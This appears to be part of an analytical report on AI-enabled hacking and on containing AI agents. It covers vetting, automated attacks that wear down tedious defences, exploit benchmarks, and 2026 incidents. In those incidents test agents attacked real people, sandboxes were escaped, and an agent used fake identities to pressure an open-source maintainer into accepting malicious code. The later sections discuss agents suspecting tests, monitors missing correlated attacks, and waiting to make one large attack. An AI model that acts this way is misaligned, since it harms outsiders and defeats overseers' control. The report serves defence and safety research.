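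Anthropic argues that this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. In one of its cases, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for redesigning them. The stated purpose was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the same work could help somebody make a paralysing agent. Anthropic's classifier let most of it through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. A stricter classifier would also have blocked people developing medicines, because the requests look the same whatever their purpose and only information about the user could tell them apart.

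Vetting also makes detection easier. Suppose a programme admits 5,000 people, ten of whom are malicious. The detector from the earlier example would raise nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms would be correct, compared with under 1% in that example. A vetted user who misuses the model can also lose more than an account, because the provider knows who they are and can report them or contact their employer.

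The burden falls mainly on legitimate users who are hard to vet, such as an independent researcher or a new, unknown laboratory, who have to wait or use a more restricted model. Genuine credentials don't settle whether a user should get access. The venom research was part of a state-supported programme, so the researcher might have passed an ordinary identity check, and the provider would still have had to decide whether to trust the institution.

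Attackers can also steal access from someone who has passed the checks. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even strict checks on a customer don't make misuse harder for an attacker who can easily steal that customer's key.

Strong safeguards at one provider may also send attackers to another. FAR.AI's researchers had described this only as a possibility, but Anthropic reports seeing it happen. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

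Both Anthropic and the US agencies want providers to share what they know about fraudulent networks. This could make switching harder, since an attacker caught by one company might lose accounts with several others at once.

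## Automated hacking: when tedium stops protecting a network

Someone who gets access to a capable AI model through a fraudulent account, a stolen key or a free download can use it to break into other organisations' computers. Many network defences work by tiring out a human attacker. In April 2026, Anthropic advised companies that such defences are "much less effective" against an attacker that can work through the tedious steps. It named extra hops between machines, rate limits, non-standard ports and text-message codes as examples.

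### Four tedious defences and three replacements

An *extra hop* is another computer that an attacker must take over before reaching the valuable one. If staff can reach the customer database only through an intermediate machine, a thief who has taken over a marketing laptop must also break into the intermediate machine, which may take a skilled person several hours.

A *port* is a numbered entrance to a computer, and each kind of service usually uses a particular one. Moving the remote login to an unusual port makes it harder to find, but there are only 65,536 ports, so a program that checks 1,000 a second can try them all in about a minute. Simple programs could do this long before AI models existed, so an unusual port only stopped attackers who didn't check the others.

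A text-message code is a second password that a company sends to the user's phone at each login. A thief who already has the first password can try to trick the user into typing the code into a fake login page. One person can run only a few of these scams at a time, but a program can run thousands.

Rate limits have the same weakness. Suppose a website allows 100 password guesses a day for each account, and the attacker has a list of 10,000 common passwords. Trying them all on one account takes 100 days. Few people would come back every day for over three months, but an attacker can schedule a program to do it.

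Anthropic prefers defences that hold "even when the attacker has unlimited patience". One is a *hardware-bound credential*, a secret key locked inside a chip in a laptop or a small plug-in device. At each login the website sends a random number, and the chip signs it without revealing the key. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake page won't work on the real site. To log in, an attacker has to get the device or take over the computer while its owner is using it.

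Another is an *expiring token*. A token is a string of characters that a program presents to prove it may use a service. Many never expire, and Anthropic warns that these are among the first things attackers will find with a model's help. A token that lasts an hour is soon useless to a thief. The criminals who used one stolen AI access key for about three weeks would have needed about 500 hourly tokens. But if they still controlled the machine that requests the tokens, they would have kept getting new ones.

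The third replacement is to remove the route. A database can accept connections only from the program that needs it, and recognise that program by a cryptographic key instead of its place in the network. An attacker on the marketing laptop then can't connect to the database, however long it spends there.

### Why small targets become worth attacking

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the choice facing a criminal who wants money with a simple formula:

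value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and exploiting it

The cost of attacking a program depends only weakly on how many people use it. An attacker has to understand the program before finding a flaw in it, whether it has a thousand users or a million. Popular programs are harder to attack because they are better tested, but Carlini and colleagues point out that a program with 10,000 users isn't 1,000 times cheaper to attack than one with 10 million.

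Suppose an attacker earns $1 per victim, and an attack takes $1 million worth of skilled labour for a popular program and $20,000 worth for a small one.

| Target and attacker | Users | Cost of the attack | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular program, skilled people | 10,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Small program, skilled people | 10,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |
| Small program, automated attack | 10,000 | $100 | $9,900 |

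The small program was safe only because attacking it wasn't worth a skilled person's time. Once an automated attack costs $100, a criminal can attack a thousand small programs and make $9.9 million, more than they would make from the popular one.

Carlini and colleagues tried the first half of this on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code, and it reported flaws in 54 extensions. They checked the reports by hand and found that 19 of the flaws were real, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw.

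That figure excludes the cost of the people who checked the reports. At one hour per report and $50 an hour, they would have cost $2,700, ten times as much as the model. Each severe flaw would then cost $990, and the attacker would have to make about a dollar from every user to break even, compared with nine cents without human checkers. Most of the saving therefore depends on models confirming their own findings with a working attack, which Carlini and colleagues found models couldn't yet do in 2025.

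Small programs also have few people to notice or fix problems. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of the flawed extensions, but only one replied and fixed the flaw.

Automation can also increase the profit per victim. Criminals who lock people's files and demand a ransom usually treat every victim alike because reading each one's documents would take too long, but a model can do the reading. A model found over 600 passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool. The model cost $60 to $100 and the tool $1.50, and Carlini and colleagues calculate that using the model is worthwhile if a password is worth more than 40 cents. Mistakes matter little to such an attacker, who loses about a tenth of the income if one attack in ten fails because the model imagined a flaw.

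The formula leaves out the risk of getting caught, which grows when a criminal attacks many small targets. If each of 1,000 attacks has a 0.1% chance of leading the police to the attacker, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Chop shop owners faced the same problem with hidden trackers in stolen cars. The risk of getting caught helps defenders only if the attacker lives somewhere the police can make an arrest.

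### What automated attackers can do

By 2026, models could turn a flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of this skill at Anthropic. The first used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' scripts. Claude Mythos Preview gained full control of that component through 21 of them, while no other model succeeded with any under the same conditions. The second test allowed two hours for each of 898 known flaws in widely used software. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15.

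In the first test, the model received the published fix for each flaw, which shows where the flaw is. In the second, it received a description of the flaw, and some of the software's protections were normally switched off. The third test was closer to a real theft. The models had to find flaws in 12 programs that hold cryptocurrency and then exploit them in a simulation. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in the simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model.

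These scores soon went out of date. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the browser test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, so the perfect score partly reflects an easy set of old flaws. On the test with 898 flaws, Astra scored 42.4%, compared with 17.5% (157 successes) for Mythos Preview, although the two companies may not have run the test in the same way.

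More reliable attacks can also be harder to detect. The publicly known exploits for one browser flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. A failed attack may crash a program and alert somebody, and an attacker who succeeds more often needs fewer attempts. Automated attackers therefore won't necessarily reveal themselves by making thousands of clumsy attempts.

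The most direct evidence about whole networks comes from *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the first model to get through its range imitating a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building this range and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

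GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the imaginary company's research systems without human help in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The model costs about $11 an hour ($168 for 15.4 hours). If an extra hop takes three hours to get past, it adds about $33 to the cost of an attack using the model, compared with $600 for a specialist who charges $200 an hour. The hop still delays the attacker by three hours, but the added expense is about 95% lower.

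AISI's test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. It had also switched off one of the Windows protections for stored passwords, which didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in.

A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to close to them. Having no network path to a system is a good barrier, but the designers didn't know this path existed. Zero Energy had other barriers as well as friction, including encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators, and the models still reached their goal. A barrier works only until somebody finds a hole in it, and looking for holes is the kind of tedious work that attackers can now automate. Anthropic's distinction between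 friction and barriers is useful, but a company can't be sure whether a defence it has built is friction or a barrier.

Companies therefore also have to fix flaws quickly. Models are good at finding a flaw from the published patch that fixes it, so anyone who delays installing the patch is vulnerable. Anthropic recommends patching internet-facing programs within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and it calls a two-week approval process for such changes a security risk in itself. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

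### If somebody had been watching

Zero Energy ran automated security software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and ready to respond. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore can't show whether the models would escape detection on a live network. The $168 reflects only the effort of the attack, not the risk of being caught.

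Suppose a response team has a fixed chance each hour of noticing the intruder and removing it from the network. The table gives the chance that the attack finishes first.

| Chance of stopping the intruder each hour | Fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run (5.3 hours) | Median GPT-6.2 Astra run (15.4 hours) | Median GPT-6 Astra run (42.6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
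| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 57% | 20% | 1% |

The hourly chances are invented, and the models in the test had no reason to hide. An attacker that tried to hide might be harder to notice but would probably take longer.

Friction regains much of its value when defenders are watching the network. Suppose extra hops double the median attack to 30.8 hours. This costs the attacker another $168 if nobody is watching. If defenders have a 10% chance each hour of stopping the intruder, it also cuts the attacker's chance of finishing from 20% to 4%. Delays made no difference to the attacker's chances in the earlier model of repeated attempts, because only an attempt could raise the alarm. That model fits a login page, but defenders can find an intruder inside a network at any hour, even between attempts.

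As attackers get faster, defenders need to catch them sooner. A security team with a 5% chance each hour of catching an attack would have held GPT-6 Astra to an 11% chance of success. Holding GPT-6.2 Astra to the same 11% would take a 13% chance each hour. If an attack began when the security staff went home at 6 p.m., the median GPT-6.2 Astra run would finish at about 9:24 the next morning. Staff who came in at nine would have 24 minutes to find and stop it.

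### Fast attackers and patient ones

The same automated attacker can make many attempts quickly and with little effort, or it can wait out delays and keep its activity below the level that sets off an alarm. The two approaches call for different defences.

Automation has made it cheap to attack slowly enough to avoid detection. Suppose an alarm goes off after more than 20 wrong passwords in an hour, and an attack needs 1,000 guesses. A program that makes one guess a second sets off the alarm within half a minute, but one that makes 20 an hour finishes in 50 hours without setting it off. Paying a person $50 an hour to do the same would cost $2,500, while running the program for that long costs almost nothing.

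An alarm that keeps a running total can catch both kinds of attacker. If it goes off after 200 wrong guesses in a month, the slow program sets it off after about ten hours. The attacker can respond by making 20 guesses an hour at each of 1,000 companies. No company would see anything unusual in its own hourly count, but the companies might if they compared records.

Waiting is also risky for the attacker. The owner may change the stolen password or repair the flaw, and every extra day inside a network is another chance to be found. Expiring tokens increase these risks. Suppose a token lasts an hour and the alarm goes off above 20 suspicious actions an hour. The attacker can then take at most 20 such actions per stolen token without setting it off, so an attack that needs 1,000 requires 50 thefts. If each theft has a 2% chance of being noticed, the defender has a 64% chance of noticing at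 least one. Using fewer tokens would mean acting faster, which would set off the alarm.

| Defence | Against many fast attempts | Against a patient attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fee or computing puzzle per attempt | Fails if computing is cheap | Fails, because a few attempts cost little |
| Rate limit or delay | Buys time for somebody to respond | Fails on its own |
| Alarm on attempts per hour | Works if the response is quick enough | Fails |
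| Alarm on a running total | Works if the response is quick enough | Works unless the attempts are spread widely |
| Expiring token | Fails if the attack finishes within the hour | Works unless the attacker can keep stealing new ones |
| Weekly search for intruders | Often comes too late | Has many chances to work |
| Hard barrier | Works until somebody finds a flaw | Works until a flaw appears, and the attacker can wait for one |

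Quick repairs also matter against patient attackers, as the last row shows. An attacker who has mapped a company's network can wait months, then attack on the day a flaw in one of its programs becomes public.

### The attacks so far, and automated defence

The attacks the NCSC had seen by November 2026 were less sophisticated than the one on Zero Energy. The agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were combining programs originally made for red teams with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The agency believes AI hasn't made established security practice obsolete but leaves less room for error at organisations that neglect the basics.

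This is the best reason not to despair about automated hacking. If the weaknesses were all familiar, ordinary precautions such as installing security patches could probably have stopped many of the attacks, however patient the program was. But the agency could count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and careful intruders are less likely to be noticed. It also made its assessment a week before AISI published the Zero Energy result, which the agency called "a significant step up in cyber capability".

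Many of these attacks should have been easy to notice. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the programs tried one internet-facing service after another "in quick succession", which an alarm on attempts per hour is designed to detect. A person who studies one company and tries one promising weakness is much less conspicuous. But conspicuous attacks are easier to catch only if defenders can see what is happening on their networks. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reports that, after two simulated attacks with very different outcomes, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that many organisations fail to spot intruders because their teams work in isolation, they run too many different technologies, and they can't see enough of what happens on their cloud services.

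Defenders can automate some of their monitoring. Suppose a company's security software raises 1,000 alarms a day and each takes a person ten minutes to investigate. Investigating them all would take 21 people working eight-hour days. A company with three analysts can investigate 144, so it picks those that look most serious, and a patient attacker can hide among the rest. Anthropic recommends having a model investigate every alarm first, with permission to read the company's records but not to change anything. If that cost 50 cents an alarm, the company would pay $500 a day for all 1,000. In the inspection game, cheaper checks were also what reduced theft in the long run.

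The model might dismiss a real alarm. Anthropic suggests starting with a single noisy type of alarm and comparing the model's verdicts with a human reviewer's for two weeks. That test is too weak by itself, because if one alarm in 1,000 is real, a model that dismissed everything would still agree with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time. The company should also stage some harmless attacks and count how many the model catches. Anthropic already recommends staged attacks, but to find out which kinds of attack a company's records would reveal.

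The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though they can still do a lot with it. One likely reason is that defenders' mistakes do more harm. A criminal whose program wastes an hour on a flaw that doesn't exist has lost about $11 at the rate in AISI's test. If a company's program mistakes the payroll system for an intruder and shuts it down, the company has disrupted its own operations, as an attacker might have.

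Anthropic leaves the decision to cut off a system to people, while models gather evidence and take notes. Futurescot describes a longer-term NCSC vision that goes further, with "blue" agents detecting and containing breaches in real time. When an attack takes 15 hours, waiting half an hour for a person to decide is a small risk if someone is available. Anthropic also recommends deciding in advance who can authorise emergency steps. A company could let a program disconnect a single laptop at night, since a mistake would make one employee lose some working time, but require a person's approval to shut down payroll.

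## AI agents as the attacker: what changed after the 2026 testing incidents

In the attacks described so far, a person chose the target, even if a program carried out most of the attack. In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents attacked real people and projects that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents the same summer. Testers and developers then had to protect outsiders from the agents they were running.

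### The incident at AISI

AISI had seven models attack two simulated networks, in 122 runs, to compare the networks. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

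In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents took these actions between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour it had stopped every run. AISI detected the activity late because it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Until then, the main protection was the caution of the people the agents approached. AISI says several of the attempts nearly succeeded.

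The agents apparently did all this to finish their task. A mistake in the instructions for some runs made the task look impossible by the intended route, although Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the information it needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. AI control measures are designed for hostile systems, but they should also help against one that is merely overeager.

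### What AISI and OpenAI changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes. By October 1 it had made all three and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and finer network controls limit what it can reach, so both measures act as barriers. Monitoring during a test can detect an action as it happens and flag or block it early enough to prevent harm. The redesigned tests also give agents less opportunity. Their designers assume that an agent may overstep, so they limit in advance how far it could get, and they check that each task can be solved as intended. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

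OpenAI's incident was more serious. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that during internal hacking tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the attack on Hugging Face involved over 17,000 actions in one weekend. It also says that an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that agents on separate tasks were communicating with one another, but that nobody understood what this meant.

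OpenAI began rebuilding its research systems in August. Code written by a model now has to run in stronger *sandboxes*, closed environments that isolate a program from everything else. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI also redrew its network boundaries so that breaking into one program can't by itself open a path to the internet. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the change to a series of incidents.

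OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out different safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Once employees start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds safeguards against misuse.

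| Change | Type |
|---|---|
| AISI: internet access only where staff can justify it | Barrier |
| AISI: monitoring that can block an action during a test | Detection before the harm |
| AISI: tests that limit what an agent could do and that it can solve as intended | Less opportunity and less to gain |
| OpenAI: offline training, stronger sandboxes and layered network boundaries | Barrier |
| OpenAI: automatic stops and a 35-second halt | Detection with a quick response |
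| OpenAI: closer monitoring when employees use a model | Detection |

Nothing in the table relies on making an attack tedious. A stronger sandbox takes more work to escape, but its purpose is to keep the agent inside.

The 35-second halt would help against an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If the weekend lasted 48 hours, the agents averaged about six of their 17,000 actions a minute, so they would manage three or four more before the halt took effect. But if Not For Private Gain's account is right, the long delay at OpenAI was between the first signs in May and someone understanding them, which a faster off switch wouldn't shorten.

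OpenAI also proposed a check on its own decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced training run that rewards a model for success. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### What an agent stands to gain and lose

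An attack is worth making if (1 − p)B − pS − c is positive, as explained at the start of this report. Each term changes when the attacker is an AI agent.

The effort cost c is mostly computation, which the operator pays for. An agent has no reason to save computation unless its instructions, training or budget give it one, and it doesn't get bored. OpenAI describes a model that worked for an hour to get past a restriction so that it could publish a result, where earlier models had given up. At the $11 an hour that GPT-6.2 Astra cost in AISI's hardest network test, that hour would cost the operator $11. Anthropic's warning about friction therefore applies here too. The operator can cap the agent's spending, but this only ends the attempt when the money runs out and doesn't deter the agent.

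The sanction S could be shutdown or retraining, but these deter an agent only if its aims give it a reason to avoid them. If an agent cares only about finishing its current task, shutting it down halfway makes the attempt fail, which isn't a sanction as defined here, and shutting it down afterwards takes away nothing it cares about. An agent with longer-term aims might care a great deal about being shut down, but it would then also have a reason to resist. A developer probably shouldn't want S to be large if that requires the agent to have such aims.

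Retraining can still be useful even if the prospect of it doesn't deter an AI system from attacking, because it may remove the system's tendency to attack. Similarly, jailing a car thief prevents thefts even if the thief never thought about prison.

If an attacker faces no sanction (S = 0) and an attack takes no effort (c = 0), attacking is worthwhile at any detection probability below 100%. The threshold was 90% for the laptop thief, who also faced no sanction but had to make some effort.

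Developers can influence the gain B more easily than the other terms. In AISI's tests, the gain was solving the task, so an agent with an honest way to solve it gains less by attacking. Suppose the honest route works 80% of the time, while an attack works unless somebody notices it, in which case the agent loses its chance at the task. Attacking is then better only if the detection probability is below 20%. If the honest route never works, attacking is better at any detection probability below 100%. Fairly modest monitoring can therefore be enough to deter an agent that weighs its chances, if developers check that the task can be solved honestly.

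### Do agents weigh the consequences?

It isn't clear that agents weigh their chances like this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident at AISI in a simulation. Just before it submitted the malicious code, Mythos 5 was relying on a summary of its work. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and then let the model continue.

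Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers instead stopped and asked it about the maintainer, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Of the six other models compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where they gave that kind of answer.

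An explicit prohibition was much better at preventing attacks than information about the victim. When the summary also included a section instructing the model not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Even 3% would be worrying, because the agent's own notes prohibited the attack.

In the replays where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Written reasoning may not reflect everything that influences a model's behaviour. But if an agent doesn't consider the consequences of an attack, a defender can't deter it by making those consequences worse.

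Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
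| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Effort and barriers evidently still stop some agents. In one run, Mythos 5 dropped its plan after it failed to get an email account and a CAPTCHA blocked it. But GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same tendencies might get past the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5. OpenAI's two later models in the table both attacked more often than GPT-5.5, although they usually gave a better reason when they stopped.

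### What an agent believes about being watched

The p in the condition is the attacker's own estimate, and an AI agent's estimate can be far from the truth. Recent models often suspect that they are in a test. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may see no harm in attacking them, so a test would make it look worse than it is. But a model may also behave better than it otherwise would if it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

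In 89% of its runs on the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in under 10%. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models considered this much more often, and they also attacked much less.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this.

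Tests could greatly understate how often a model attacks if it suspects a test less often during real work. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test and attacks 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of tests but only 10% of real tasks, it will attack in 1% of tests and 18% of real tasks. If it also suspected a test in 95% of real tasks, that mistaken belief would protect the public as well as real monitoring would, for as long as the belief lasted.

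A developer could try to raise the agent's estimate of its risk of being caught by telling it that somebody reviews its work. As with the warehouse searches, this is likely to work only if the reviews happen and the agent has reason to believe they do. It might not work even then, because in the replays Mythos 5 often concluded on very weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated, and so kept to its plan.

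### Many copies with one policy

An AI company may run thousands of copies of the same model, and they all share one *policy*, the rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Catching one copy in an attack therefore exposes a tendency that all the others have, whereas catching one car thief reveals little about what the next will do. The company can then withdraw or retrain the whole model.

Copies of a model that share a policy may not all attack. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only nine of its 43 runs at AISI, partly because circumstances differed and partly because a model's choices involve some chance. But an alert about one run led AISI to review all 122 runs, and the review uncovered the other cases.

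Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of being noticed, independently of the others.

| Number of attacks | Chance that all of them escape notice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

A detector that misses 19 attacks in 20 will almost certainly expose a system that attacks 100 times. On average, 19 attacks go unnoticed before the first catch. If each does $1,000 of damage, the company running the system loses about $19,000 before it discovers the attacks, which it can probably afford. But if a single attack does $10 million of damage, the same detector leaves an expected loss of $9.5 million from that attack.

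A system that weighed its chances would see the same difference. If being caught once ended all its attacks, it could expect 19 small attacks to succeed before then, so a single attack worth more than 20 small ones would have a higher expected value. Improving detection of small attacks might therefore give such a system more reason to wait for a large one.

The 0.6% also assumes that the attacks are independent, which is doubtful when they come from copies of one model. If all the copies attack in the same way, a monitor that misses the first attack may miss every one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the monitor can't recognise this model's attacks and a 10% chance that it notices half of them. The average detection probability is still 5%, but the chance that all 100 attacks go unnoticed is now 90%. Monitors that score well on standard tests have also missed more attacks that were better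 prepared, so a measured detection rate of 5% or 50% may be too optimistic.

Detecting an attack also doesn't help until somebody recognises it as one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into outsiders' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 test records. The scan missed the fourth, which happened in January and came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. After seven months, a developer can still learn from an incident and retrain the model, but can no longer stop the incident.

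### Checks before the action

Detection therefore suits small, repeated harms, because the defender can accept the first few and prevent the rest. For rare, irreversible harms, the defender needs a barrier or a check before the action takes effect. The maintainer's review in the AISI incident was such a check. It worked on the first attempt and didn't require anyone to know that the contributor was an AI.

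Such checks are hard to keep up when there are many. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user's permission for each potentially risky step. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, but the report also found that users paid less attention the more requests they saw.

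A sandbox that let the agent work freely inside fixed limits reduced the number of requests by 84%. At that rate, a user who used to see 100 requests a day would see 16 and could spend about six times as long on each, so this barrier also improved human review.

Anthropic has since automated some of the approvals. The automatic check catches about 83% of the actions that go further than the user wanted, before they take effect. That is useful for an agent that might tidy up the wrong folder. But a 17% chance of missing an action is far too high if it would wipe a company's only copy of its customer records, and it would be safer not to give the agent the password to those records. Anthropic argues for keeping passwords and keys from agents in general, because an agent can't leak one that never enters its sandbox.

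Barriers can make detection harder. The sealed environment Anthropic built for Claude Cowork, another of its agents, also blocked the security software that companies use to monitor their employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve a record of events afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that seals off an agent has to build monitoring into that environment or accept that it may learn of a failure late.

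Barriers also fail. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable and the part that broke was one it had written itself. In the four cases from its tests, everybody was relying on a barrier that didn't exist.

For now, the main protection against a catastrophe may be that the models aren't capable enough to cause one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, the low risk is little evidence of how well the same safeguards would hold against a more capable model.
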